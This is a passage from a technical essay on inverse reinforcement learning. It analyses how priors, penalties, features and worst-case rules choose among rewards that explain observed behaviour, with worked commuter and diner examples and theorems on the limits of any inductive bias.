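| Gaussian, centred on 0 | (3.1, 2.8) | (3.1, 2.8) |
| Laplace, density $\propto e^{-\lvert r\rvert}$ | (5.6, 0) | (3.2, 2.7) |

The Laplace prior penalises the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, so its most probable reward function gives all the reward for reaching the café, where discounting does not shrink it. The Gaussian prior penalises the sum of their squares, so spreading the reward over both steps lowers the penalty.

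The difference matters if the discount factor falls to 0.5. The café route is then worth $x + 0.5y$, which is 4 under the true reward, so the commuter should drive straight to work. She should also do so under all the mean rewards in the table and under the most probable reward for the Gaussian prior. Under the most probable reward for the Laplace prior, the café route is still worth 5.6, so she should take it. That would be right for someone who loves cafés and doesn't care about getting to work, so how good the Laplace prior is depends on how common such people are.

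### Returning the mean or the most probable reward

A strong argument for planning with the mean reward is that the policy optimal for it has the lowest average regret, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for the posterior mean. The mean reward stays the same when the dynamics change, so an observer can compute it once and plan with it in any environment that has the same states and actions.

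The average in this argument is over the learner's posterior. It equals the average over real agents if $Q$ and $D$ have the same mean reward within each ambiguity class. A prior can therefore be wrong about the spread of preferences and still lead to the best plan, but a small error in the mean can lead the learner to choose the worse of two close options.

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean also averages over rewards that contradict the observed behaviour. A Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes by the agent, so with finite data these rewards keep some probability. In their example, five states lie in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to go right. The observer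 knows the three middle rewards and gives the two end rewards normal priors centred on their true values, with a standard deviation of 1. Under the posterior mean, the return action is optimal in the leftmost state with these priors, and in the two leftmost states with a uniform prior. The most probable reward reproduces the agent's policy in both cases.

This example is weaker evidence against using the mean reward than it seems. Choi and Kim also restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1, which leaves the peaks of the normal priors at 0.1 and 1 but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. So the observer's mean reward was wrong before she saw any data, while her most probable reward was already correct. The result for the uniform prior does not have this flaw, but it still depends on limited data. If the observer knows the complete policy and knows that it is optimal, a set of linear inequalities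 defines the ambiguity class. Any average of rewards that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them, so the mean reward must be consistent with the behaviour.

### Priors inside non-Bayesian algorithms

Many IRL algorithms look for the reward that maximises a measure of fit minus a penalty. Choi and Kim point out that this is a search for the most probable reward. If $f_{\text{fit}}$ measures how well a reward explains the data, then

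$$\log Q(R \mid \text{data}) = \beta f_{\text{fit}}(\text{data}; R) + \log Q(R) + \text{constant},$$

and the penalty takes the place of $-\log Q(R)$. A penalty of $\lambda \lVert R \rVert^2$ corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance $1/(2\lambda)$, and a penalty on absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim work out the equivalent priors for several well-known methods. The Laplace entry in the table below is a result of Ramachandran and Amir.

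| Algorithm | What it counts as a good fit | Equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, complete policy known | the observed policy is optimal | Laplace |
| Ng and Russell, sampled trajectories | the demonstrations earn nearly the optimal return | uniform |
| Maximum-margin planning, without its loss term | the demonstrations earn nearly the optimal return | Gaussian |
| Policy matching | predicted action frequencies are close to observed ones | uniform |
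| Maximum entropy | the demonstrations are probable | uniform |
| Maximum entropy with a squared penalty | the demonstrations are probable | Gaussian |

Maximum-margin planning looks for small reward weights under which the demonstrator's policy beats every alternative by a clear margin. Its penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but its designers wanted an algorithm that imitates well and didn't need to believe that people's rewards follow a normal distribution.

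The table does not specify which reward the algorithms with a uniform prior choose, because all rewards in an ambiguity class within the allowed range are equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that in maximum-entropy methods the optimiser breaks such ties.

One can sometimes work out how an algorithm chooses among rewards that fit equally well. Under the Boltzmann and MCE models, potential shaping and redistribution never change the likelihood, so its gradient has no component in those directions, and plain gradient ascent on a table of rewards never moves along them. If gradient ascent converges to the ambiguity class, it reaches the reward in that class nearest its starting point. Starting from zero, it returns the commuter's reward as (3.1, 2.8), exactly as a Gaussian prior would. Starting from (0, 6),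 it returns about (0.1, 6.1). Both runs fit the data perfectly, and neither uses an explicit prior.

Features have a more drastic effect, because if the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features, every reward outside that family has a prior probability of zero. Suppose a designer allows a reward for leaving the café for the office but none for going to the café. Then $x = 0$, and the commuter's behaviour implies that $y$ is about 6.2. A designer who allows a reward only for going to the café gets $x = 5.6$ and $y = 0$. Either choice makes the answer unique, but the designer's assumption resolves the ambiguity, even though the algorithm may appear to have done so.

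The units of a feature also affect which reward is chosen. Suppose the program represents the café reward as $x = 10u$ and penalises $u^2 + y^2$ very lightly. Large values of $x$ then incur a much smaller penalty, because $u^2 = x^2/100$. The best fit is about (5.56, 0.05), almost the same as the Laplace answer, and at a discount factor of 0.5 it again sends the commuter to the café. More generally, if rewards are $R = \Phi w$ for a matrix of features $\Phi$, independent Gaussian weights with variance $\sigma^2$ imply a Gaussian prior on rewards with covariance $\sigma^2 \Phi\Phi^{\top}$, so states with similar features get similar rewards.

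The architecture of a neural network also acts as a prior over rewards, although this prior rarely has a simple formula. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so places that look alike tend to get similar rewards. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, is a Gaussian prior on the weights, but the prior it implies over rewards depends on how the network combines those weights. Stopping training early keeps the learned reward closer to the network's random initial reward.

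### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Making every reward equally likely is also a choice that affects the result. It favoured the café route in the earlier example, and it makes some rankings of policies more likely than others.

Suppose the commuter again has the option to linger at the café, and that her four rewards are drawn from the same uniform distribution as before. She has three routes: driving straight to work, leaving the café promptly, and lingering there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four rankings that put the direct drive first or last have a probability of about 18.8% each, and the two that put it in the middle have about 12.5% each. If all six rankings were equally likely, each would have a probability of 16.7%. The probabilities differ because the two café routes share the reward for reaching the café, so they tend to be good or bad together.

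Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which an agent can either stay in one state forever or move permanently to another, where it has two actions. A policy specifies an action in each state, so there are four deterministic policies. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, staying is optimal if its reward exceeds both rewards available in the other state. If rewards are drawn uniformly, each of the two policies that stay is optimal for one in six draws, and each of the two that leave is optimal for one in three, whereas an even split would give each policy one in four. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that this imbalance disappears for deterministic policies if one averages over all possible transition functions, but an observer who works in one particular environment can still face it.

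The effect of a uniform prior also depends on how the programmer writes the reward. Suppose stew is worth 0.4 to a diner and salad is worth an unknown amount $r$ between 0 and 1. If $r$ is uniform, salad is better with probability 0.6 and has a mean value of 0.5. If the programmer instead writes $r = u^2$ to keep rewards from going negative, and makes $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, salad is better with probability 0.37 and has a mean value of 0.33. The waiter should therefore bring salad under the first prior and stew under the second, whether he chooses the dish that is more likely to be better or the one with the higher mean value.

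The most probable reward can also change when the same distribution is written in a different variable. If $u$ is uniform, its density has no peak, but the density of $r$ is $1/(2\sqrt{r})$, which is highest near zero. The probability that salad beats stew is the same in either variable. This is a reason to choose the most probable equivalence class, as the formula for the best achievable success rate requires, rather than the reward with the highest density.

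### The average of all feasible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli respond to the bias of the uniform prior by constructing one that treats all policies alike. They use the fact that any reward that makes a policy optimal in every state has the form

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a) V(s') + A(s,a),$$

where $V$ is the value of each state under optimal behaviour. The advantage $A$ is zero for the actions the policy takes and zero or negative for the others.

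One method sets limits on the value function $V$ and the advantage function $A$, and uses a uniform prior over the rewards within these limits. Converting $V$ and $A$ into a reward scales volumes by a factor that depends on the policy, so the method adjusts the limits on $V$ to cancel this factor. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability of being optimal.

With this prior, the mean reward for an observed policy, which they call the *centroid*, has a simple formula. The values $V$ average to zero, and every action that the agent avoids has the same average advantage. Up to scaling and a constant, the centroid is therefore 1 for each action the agent takes and 0 for each action she avoids. In states where nobody has seen her act, their algorithm divides the 1 equally among the actions. For noisy behaviour the centroids are

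$$\log \pi(a \mid s) \quad \text{(MCE)}, \qquad \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_b \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{(Boltzmann)}.$$

An observer can estimate them by counting actions, without a sampler and without knowing the transition function.

The drawback of this simplicity is that planning with the centroid just copies the agent when the observer has seen her policy in every state. The Boltzmann centroid is 0 for her most frequent action in each state and at most 0 for the rest, so always taking the most frequent action is optimal under any dynamics and any discount factor. The same argument applies to the centroid for optimal behaviour. The commuter's centroid is 0 for going to the café and −0.6 for driving straight to work, so going to the café is optimal under it even at $\gamma = 0.5$, when she would do better to drive. Lazzati and Metelli recognise that their method favours repeating the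 demonstrated actions. It can lead to different behaviour where the agent's usual action is forbidden or where nobody has seen her act, but it can't help a waiter who has run out of soup choose between salad and stew, because both get 0.

They also stress that they use their prior purely as a mathematical tool and do not assume that true rewards come from it. The prior could hardly describe a population of agents, since it changes with the environment even when nobody's preferences do. The centroid gives the lowest average regret if the mean of $D$ within the ambiguity class ranks policies in the same order as the centroid. Giving every policy an equal chance does not make this more likely, as in the earlier three-action example.

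### Guarding against the worst case

In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli do without a distribution over rewards. They take the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains every reward compatible with the evidence, and choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \left( \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi) \right).$$

When the evidence is a complete policy, the feasible set is the ambiguity class. The method also gives the greatest possible loss, so the observer can tell whether she needs more evidence before acting.

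One example has three actions and two feasible rewards, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Acting on either reward risks a loss of 1 if the other is the true one, while the third action loses 0.5 under both. Neither reward, nor any mixture of the two, makes the third action the unique best choice. An algorithm that must return a reward consistent with the evidence could therefore never return one that does.

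In the three-action example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the agent's favourite action $a$ is unavailable, and $b$ is better than $c$ with probability $p$. The worst-case rule chooses between $b$ and $c$ by tossing a coin, so its average reward is 0.5 lower than the better action's, whatever $p$ is.

| $p$ | Expected regret of "$b$ above $c$" | Of the best rule for this $p$ | Of the worst-case rule |
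|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The worst-case rule's expected regret exceeds the best rule's by $0.5 - \min(p, 1-p)$. Using it amounts to assuming the least helpful distribution, here $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9$ its expected regret is five times that of the best rule, but at $p = 0.1$ it does much better than someone who confidently ranks $b$ first. Anyone with even weak evidence that $p$ is above one half will do better on average by choosing $b$.

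The same rule applies when the observer needs a number instead of a policy. In one simulation, the evidence is consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02 for an agent's preference for one policy over another. The estimate that minimizes the worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be off by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64. The midpoint is also the average if the true values are spread evenly over this range, but not if most of them lie near one end.

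Worst-case choice requires no assumption about how likely each feasible reward is, but it does require limits on which rewards are possible. Lazzati and Metelli show in their work on centroids that, without a bound on rewards, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss in some problems. The limits also influence the choice. Suppose an optimal diner always orders soup, and the observer allows salad to be worth between 0 and 1 and stew between 0 and 2. When soup runs out, a waiter who always brings salad risks a loss of 2, and one who always brings stew risks a loss of 1. Under the worst-case rule, the waiter brings stew two times out of three, which limits the expected loss to 2/3. If both dishes had the same limits, the waiter would bring them equally often.

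### Starting from a stated guess

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, ask the user for a guess at the agent's reward. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If the agent behaves optimally, their method returns the cost function nearest to the guess among all those that make her behaviour optimal. If she may be making mistakes, it minimises

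$$\alpha \lVert c - \hat{c} \rVert^2 + \big(\text{agent's expected cost under } c - \text{lowest possible cost under } c\big),$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the guess and $\alpha$ sets how much weight it gets relative to the demonstrations. Without the guess, the method has no basis for choosing among the costs that explain the behaviour. At $\alpha = 0$, a cost of zero everywhere achieves a perfect score, because every policy is then optimal.

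Junca and Leiva speak of prior beliefs but use a single guess, not a probability distribution. In Choi and Kim's terms, however, their method finds the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on the guess. Using it therefore means assuming that true rewards cluster around the guess and deviate from it equally in all directions. But a user may be sure that the commuter wants to get to work and have little idea whether she likes cafés, and the method has only one $\alpha$ for both beliefs.

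In the version of the commuter example where $x + 0.9y = 5.6$, an observer who guesses that she cares only about getting to work might start from (0, 5). The nearest reward that fits her behaviour is about (0.6, 5.5). An observer who thinks she loves cafés might start from (6, 0) and end at about (5.8, −0.2). At a discount factor of 0.5, the best choice under the reward learned from the first guess is to drive straight to the office, which is correct, while the best choice under the other is to go to the café.

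## Why every inductive bias fails under some distribution of rewards

Priors, penalties, features and stated guesses are all ways to choose one reward that fits an observed policy. Each is an inductive bias in the sense used earlier, a function $I$ with $f(I(x)) = x$ for every policy $x$ that the behavioural model $f$ can produce. Such a function succeeds on a true reward $R^*$ if $I(f(R^*))$ is equivalent to $R^*$. According to Skalse and Abate's Theorem 77, it succeeds on every possible $R^*$ exactly when any two rewards that produce the same policy are equivalent, whichever $I$ the algorithm uses.

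The proof is short. Suppose first that there is no counterexample. The learned reward produces the same policy as the true one, so the two are equivalent. Now suppose that $I$ succeeds for every true reward, and take any two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ that produce the same policy $x$. The algorithm sees $x$ in both cases, so it returns the same reward $I(x)$ in both cases. Since it succeeds both times,

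$$R_1 \equiv I(x) \equiv R_2,$$

where $\equiv$ means "is equivalent to". So $R_1$ and $R_2$ are not a counterexample.

The second half of this proof does not use the condition $f(I(x)) = x$, so an algorithm cannot avoid failure by returning a reward that contradicts the behaviour. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are a counterexample, any function of the policy fails for at least one of them.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, as ways to single out one reward. The theorem also applies to these, because a normalisation is an inductive bias unless the true rewards satisfy it.

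### When the behavioural model is wrong

Theorem 79 extends this result to misspecification, where the learner assumes a model $f$ but the behaviour comes from another rule $g$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if every reward that fits the observed policy under $f$ is equivalent to the true one. They also require that $g$ never produces a policy that $f$ rules out, that $f$ and $g$ differ, and that the learner would succeed if $f$ were true. The theorem shows that, for every inductive bias $I$, this definition is unchanged if only the reward the algorithm returns has to be equivalent to the true one.

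This is because of the last requirement. If $I$ succeeds on behaviour that $f$ produces, then by the previous argument each ambiguity class of $f$ contains only equivalent rewards. All inductive biases then return equivalent rewards for the same policy, so they either all succeed or all fail on behaviour from $g$.

Without that requirement, the choice of $I$ can matter. Suppose a learner assumes that people order coffee only if they strongly prefer it, and that people with a mild preference for coffee order tea. In fact, everyone orders the drink they prefer. If the learner infers from every tea order that the customer prefers tea, it is right about which drink every customer prefers. If it infers a mild preference for coffee instead, it is wrong about everyone who prefers tea. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, the first learner is not robust, because it would misjudge people with a mild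 preference for coffee if its own model were true. They reasonably regard such successes as spurious, since they depend on $g$ happening to avoid the blind spots of $f$, but a learner with a wrong model and a lucky bias can still sometimes get the right answer.

### From one bad reward to a bad distribution

Theorem 77 is about individual true rewards and contains no probabilities. The constructions below follow from it and the definition of the success rate.

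Suppose a learner returns (3, 2, 0) for soup, salad and stew whenever an optimal diner orders soup. If every diner's true reward is (3, 0, 2), the learner is always wrong about the second-best dish. The same construction works for any counterexample. At least one of its two rewards, $R'$, is not equivalent to $I(x)$. If $D$ puts all its probability on $R'$, the success rate is zero.

A population in which everyone has exactly the same reward is hard to take seriously, but the argument doesn't need one. Let $D_0$ be any distribution that gives some probability to every region of the space of rewards, and let $\delta_{R'}$ be the distribution that always yields $R'$. Under the mixture

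$$D = (1-\eta)\,\delta_{R'} + \eta\, D_0,$$

the success rate is at most $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, every kind of diner can turn up, and the learner still fails at least 99% of the time.

Most of the diners don't need to have identical rewards either. Small changes to (3, 0, 2) leave soup first and stew second, so $D$ can spread its 99% over a small region around that point. This is harder when behaviour is noisy, because nearby rewards usually produce slightly different policies under the Boltzmann model. An algorithm could in principle err for one policy and be right for all its neighbours, so a smooth distribution can defeat an algorithm only if there are counterexamples for a whole range of policies.

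Randomising gives some protection. The waiter's coin toss between salad and stew, for example, is right half the time in any town. But the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful as the options multiply. Suppose an ambiguity class contains $k$ rewards, no two of them equivalent, and the algorithm picks at random. Its probabilities of returning something equivalent to each reward add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than $1/k$. If the distribution is concentrated on that reward, the algorithm succeeds at most $1/k$ of the time. With five other dishes on the menu, the best guarantee is one in five for naming the diner's next favourite and one in 120 for putting all five in order.

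In all these cases, the distribution under which an algorithm fails depends on the algorithm's rule for choosing a reward. If 99% of diners have the reward $R'$, a different algorithm that returns $R'$ will be right at least 99% of the time. Other distributions are hard for every algorithm. If the $k$ rewards are equally likely, no algorithm succeeds more than $1/k$ of the time, whatever its inductive bias.

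### Bad populations that look like good ones

Now suppose that every ambiguity class contains a counterexample, as can happen when the learned reward has to work under a new discount factor. Choose any frequencies $P(x)$ for the observed policies. For each policy $x$, there is a reward $R'_x$ that produces it and is not equivalent to $I(x)$. Consider two populations:

$$D_{\text{good}} = \sum_x P(x)\,\delta_{I(x)}, \qquad D_{\text{bad}} = \sum_x P(x)\,\delta_{R'_x}.$$

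The algorithm is always right about the first population and always wrong about the second. Yet each policy has the same frequency in both populations, so any record of behaviour is equally probable under both. The two towns in the three-action example are a milder case. Adding a small share of other rewards within each class makes the populations more varied without changing the policy frequencies.

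Observing the whole population before choosing an inductive bias doesn't help the learner. Once the frequencies are fixed, so is the bias it will choose, and one can then build $D_{\text{bad}}$ against that bias.

If only some classes contain counterexamples, the algorithm is always right about people whose behaviour falls in the other classes, so its success rate can't fall below their share of the population. For example, suppose 30% of diners alternate between soup and salad because they like the two equally and prefer both to stew. Only one ranking fits their behaviour, so the success rate is at least 30% whatever the other diners want.

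### How large the error must be

A learner that can't always be right might still always be close. Take two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same class, at a distance $\delta$ from each other. By the triangle inequality,

$$\delta \le d(R_1, I(x)) + d(I(x), R_2),$$

so at least one of the two errors is $\delta/2$ or more. Skalse and Abate state this bound with $\delta$ as the upper diameter of the model. They define the diameter as a supremum, which no actual pair of rewards need reach, so strictly speaking the worst error either reaches $\delta/2$ or comes as close to it as one likes.

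The choice of inductive bias matters here, though it did not for exact equivalence. Skalse and Abate give the example of a class with diameter $2\varepsilon$ and an algorithm that returns its middle, which is within $\varepsilon$ of every reward function in the class. For the optimal diner who orders soup, the diameter is about 0.87, so no rule can keep every error below 0.43. A rule that treats salad and stew as equally good keeps every error below 0.5, but one that rates salad almost as highly as soup can be off by nearly 0.87.

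A small worst-case error may not be much use in practice, though. If only salad and stew are left, ranking them equal gives the lowest possible worst-case error, 0.5, but doesn't help the waiter choose.

The same inequality also gives a bound for distributions of rewards. If half the agents have the reward $R_1$ and half have $R_2$, every algorithm has an average error of at least $\delta/2$ on them.

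Skalse and Abate prove a similar bound for a misspecified model. Suppose $R_1$ produces the same policy under the assumed model as $R_2$ does under the real one, and the two rewards are $\varepsilon$ apart. When the true reward is $R_2$, the error is at least $\varepsilon - \delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 and no class is wider than 0.1, no inductive bias can get that error below 0.5.

Skalse and Abate conclude that the inductive bias matters mainly when the diameters are small but not zero. In most of the cases they analyse, the diameter is either zero, so any bias works, or large, so no bias gives a useful guarantee. Their conclusion holds for guarantees, but nearly the opposite is true for success under a particular distribution, because classes with large diameters leave the most room for one bias to do better than another.

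### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, are well-known results of this kind in machine learning. They apply to algorithms that predict new cases from old ones and to algorithms that search for the best option. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarises them as showing that all algorithms perform equally well under a uniform distribution over problems.

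Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with someone who guesses each morning for three days whether her oatmeal will be tasty, going only by the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

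Behind the theorems is a formula that Wolpert considers more important than the uniform case. An algorithm's performance is the inner product of two lists, one recording how it does on each problem and the other how probable each problem is. The success rate in IRL can take the same form. For a finite set of possible rewards,

$$S(I) = \sum_R D(R)\,\mathbf{1}\big[I(f(R)) \equiv R\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the algorithm succeeds on $R$ and 0 otherwise. The brackets depend on the algorithm and the weights $D(R)$ depend on the world. An algorithm does well if its successes fall where the weight is.

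Wolpert's theorems differ from the IRL results in that they are about cases the algorithm has not yet seen, and a large enough data set leaves no such cases. In IRL, the ambiguity remains even though the observer already has the agent's complete policy.

Testing candidates on held-out data, the remedy people trust most in prediction, also can't help IRL choose between rewards in the same ambiguity class. Those rewards predict the agent's behaviour equally well, so they get the same test score. Wolpert points out that, over all possible problems, choosing the candidate with the worst test score beats choosing the one with the best score as often as the reverse. Almost everybody assumes that choosing the best score works better in the real world, but that assumption can't separate rewards whose scores are equal.

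Wolpert's theorems, unlike Theorem 77, establish that all algorithms have the same average performance. In IRL this can be false. Suppose a diner likes soup best of four dishes, all six orders of the other three are equally likely, and the cook wants to know whether salad is her least favourite. Salad is last in two of the six orders, so a rule that returns an order with salad last is right a third of the time, and a rule that returns any other order is right two thirds of the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the equality depends on a certain symmetry in the distribution over problems. In IRL, the intended use of the reward can break that symmetry even when every reward is equally likely.

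Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly criticize the uniform distribution itself. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the observed cases carry no information about the unseen ones, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm learns anything. Wolpert replies that he uses the distribution as a tool and doesn't advocate it. He also proves that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this has the same problem, because a uniform average over distributions also needs a justification.

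They prefer a weaker statement that requires no averaging: for any rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. This is much closer to Theorem 77. They also argue that this statement doesn't justify general scepticism, because many algorithms take an explicit assumption as input along with the data and can be justified relative to it. Bayesian IRL is one such algorithm, and it can achieve the best possible success rate if its prior is the true distribution $D$. Theorem 77 gives no reason to doubt that, but it doesn't help us find $D$.

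### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

So far, the observer has had a fixed model of how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) removes that model. It describes an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the rule, rational or not, that turns the reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and has to infer the agent's reward and planner, which satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

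Any reward fits the policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward. A woman who orders soup every day may love soup and choose well. She may hate it and always choose what she likes least. Or she may not care what she eats and order soup out of habit. An observer who assumes that she chooses optimally can rule out the second explanation, but without such an assumption the observer can't rule out any of them.

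The potential loss is therefore large. Mindermann and Armstrong use a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals: whatever policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, for some reward its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible. One can see why by pairing each reward with its negative. The regrets of a policy under the two add up to

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_R(\pi'),$$

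so one of them is at least half the total.

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that assuming simple explanations are more likely, the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem, doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour also gives the policy, since one can run the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards and just follows the policy, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does together with a planner that maximises immediate reward. These degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also leaves behaviour unchanged, so the explanation that the person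 wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the true one.

They also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is far more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

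Two explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ by a few bits, and a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. If the reversed pair takes five more bits than the real one, the prior makes the real one 32 times as probable. But the reversed pair could equally be the shorter one, and then the prior favours the wrong answer. The difference in length depends on the programming language and has no evident connection with what the person wants.

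Mindermann and Armstrong's result is broader than Theorem 77 in that it allows for any kind of irrationality, and watching the person in more environments may not help. But Theorem 77 gives the exact condition for success when the model is known, and that condition sometimes holds. The simplicity result also doesn't carry over to a known model, where a simplicity prior works well if people's rewards tend to be simple. For the general case, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an algorithm needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observation can supply. People often agree about what others want, and the paper takes this as evidence that they share such assumptions.

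### Are the bad distributions contrived?

An obvious objection is that the bad distributions in this section were constructed to make an algorithm fail, and people's preferences don't form that way. Skalse and Abate raise a similar worry about their own negative results, some of which might depend on unusual rewards that rarely occur in practice.

The objection is correct that the theorem doesn't show how likely a bad distribution is. When there are counterexamples, the theorem rules out a guarantee that holds without any assumption about $D$. The claim that bad distributions are rare is itself an assumption about $D$, and how rare they are depends on the details.

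Suppose there are 100 equally common behaviours, each with two non-equivalent explanations, and the algorithm always picks the first. If the share of agents for whom the first is correct is drawn separately for each behaviour, uniformly between 0 and 1, the overall success rate will almost always be between 0.4 and 0.6, and practically never below 0.1. If the share is instead drawn once and applies to every behaviour, the success rate still averages one half, but it falls below 0.1 one time in ten.

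Real algorithms are probably closer to the second case, because they apply the same rule to every behaviour and people tend to have tastes in common. The Laplace prior, for example, led to the advice that the commuter go to the café at a discount factor of 0.5. Given her behaviour, that advice is wrong if reaching the café is worth less than 4.25 to her. It would be wrong for every such commuter in a town where people stop at cafés but mostly care about getting to work, and such a town is plausible.

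## What makes inference reliable

An observer can make inference more reliable by using an algorithm whose rule for picking rewards suits the people she is likely to meet, or by collecting evidence that leaves fewer rewards to pick from.

Knowing the true-reward distribution $D$ helps only if the algorithm uses it. Even if an observer knows that most people who choose $a$ prefer $b$ to $c$, an algorithm that ranks $c$ above $b$ will be wrong about most of them.

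Transfer has the same problem. An algorithm may return the strange rewards that shaping produces for the commuter, 11 for going to the café and −6 for leaving it promptly, even if nobody has them, instead of the sensible 2 and 4.

### A guarantee for likely rewards

Skalse and Abate therefore restrict the true reward and the learned reward together. Choose a set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ of likely rewards that has probability at least $1-\delta$ under $D$. Suppose that the algorithm returns a member of this set whenever one fits the behaviour, and that the set contains no counterexample, so that any two members that produce the same policy are equivalent. Then

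$$\Pr_{R^* \sim D}\big(R_H \equiv R^*\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

To see why, suppose the true reward is in the set. It fits the behaviour, so the algorithm has at least one fitting member to return. The learned reward must be equivalent to the true one, because any two members of the set that produce the same policy are equivalent. Similarly, if members that produce the same policy are at most $\varepsilon$ apart in STARC distance, the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$.

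When the behavioural model is correct, any algorithm's success rate is the probability under $D$ of a set of this kind. The set consists of all the rewards that the algorithm gets right. It contains the returned reward and, by the argument behind Theorem 77, no counterexample. It is hard to name such a set in advance and have a reason to believe that people's rewards lie in it.

### Which sets are free of counterexamples

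One candidate for making inference reliable is to restrict the true reward to functions of the state and action, excluding the successor state. No two such rewards differ by redistribution alone, so Skalse and Abate's proof that redistribution spoils transfer to new dynamics no longer applies. But they also point out that shaping is still possible within this set if it uses the average potential of the next state. Counterexamples to reliable transfer therefore remain.

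The commuter's two rewards are an example, since neither depends on the successor state. Suppose roadworks send her straight to the office on half of her trips to the café. Setting out for the café is then worth $2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 3.8$ under her true reward and $11 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 8.3$ under the strange one. The direct drive is worth 5 under both, so it is now the better route under her true reward, while setting out for the café is better under the strange one.

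Another candidate is the set of rewards that are zero except on a single transition. Skalse and Abate note that no two of these differ by potential shaping, so they might survive a change of discount factor. They don't rule out other counterexamples, but a short argument does so for Boltzmann and MCE behaviour if every state has at least three actions. Let $r_1(s,a)$ and $r_2(s,a)$ be the expected rewards for each action under two such reward functions. If both produce the same policy, then for some potential $\Phi$

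$$r_2(s,a) - r_1(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s).$$

The left-hand side is nonzero for at most two state-action pairs, so every state has an action for which it is zero. For that action, $\Phi(s)$ equals $\gamma$ times an average of $\Phi$ over the next states. The largest absolute value of $\Phi$ is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $\Phi$ is zero everywhere. The two rewards then have the same expected value for every action, and they agree under any discount factor.

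Rewards that agree under one set of dynamics can still disagree under another. One of the two bus rewards from earlier gives 5 for arriving, and the other gives 20 for coming back home. Each rewards a single transition, and they give boarding the same value only if the bus gets through 80% of the time.

The same argument applies to some sparse rewards. Suppose that rewards don't depend on the successor state and are nonzero for at most $k$ state-action pairs. Any two such rewards differ on at most $2k$ pairs, so if every state has more than $2k$ actions, noisy behaviour determines the reward exactly. The inferred reward then transfers to any dynamics and any discount factor.

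With fewer actions, sparsity may not distinguish between rewards that fit the behaviour. In the version of the commuter example without lingering, a reward only for going to the café and a reward only for leaving it both fit her behaviour, and each has one nonzero entry apart from the 5 for driving. At a discount factor of 0.5, only the first still makes the café the better choice. Tasks with a goal often have the same problem, because an agent rewarded for being at the goal gets the reward whatever it does there.

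Skalse and Abate assume, without proof, that there are no counterexamples for sparse or simple rewards in general. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that rarely change over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and extends each period of constant reward as far as the behaviour allows. They prove that the resulting reward has the fewest changes of any that fit the behaviour. It is guaranteed to be the true reward only if the true reward also has this minimum number of changes and no other reward that fits does.

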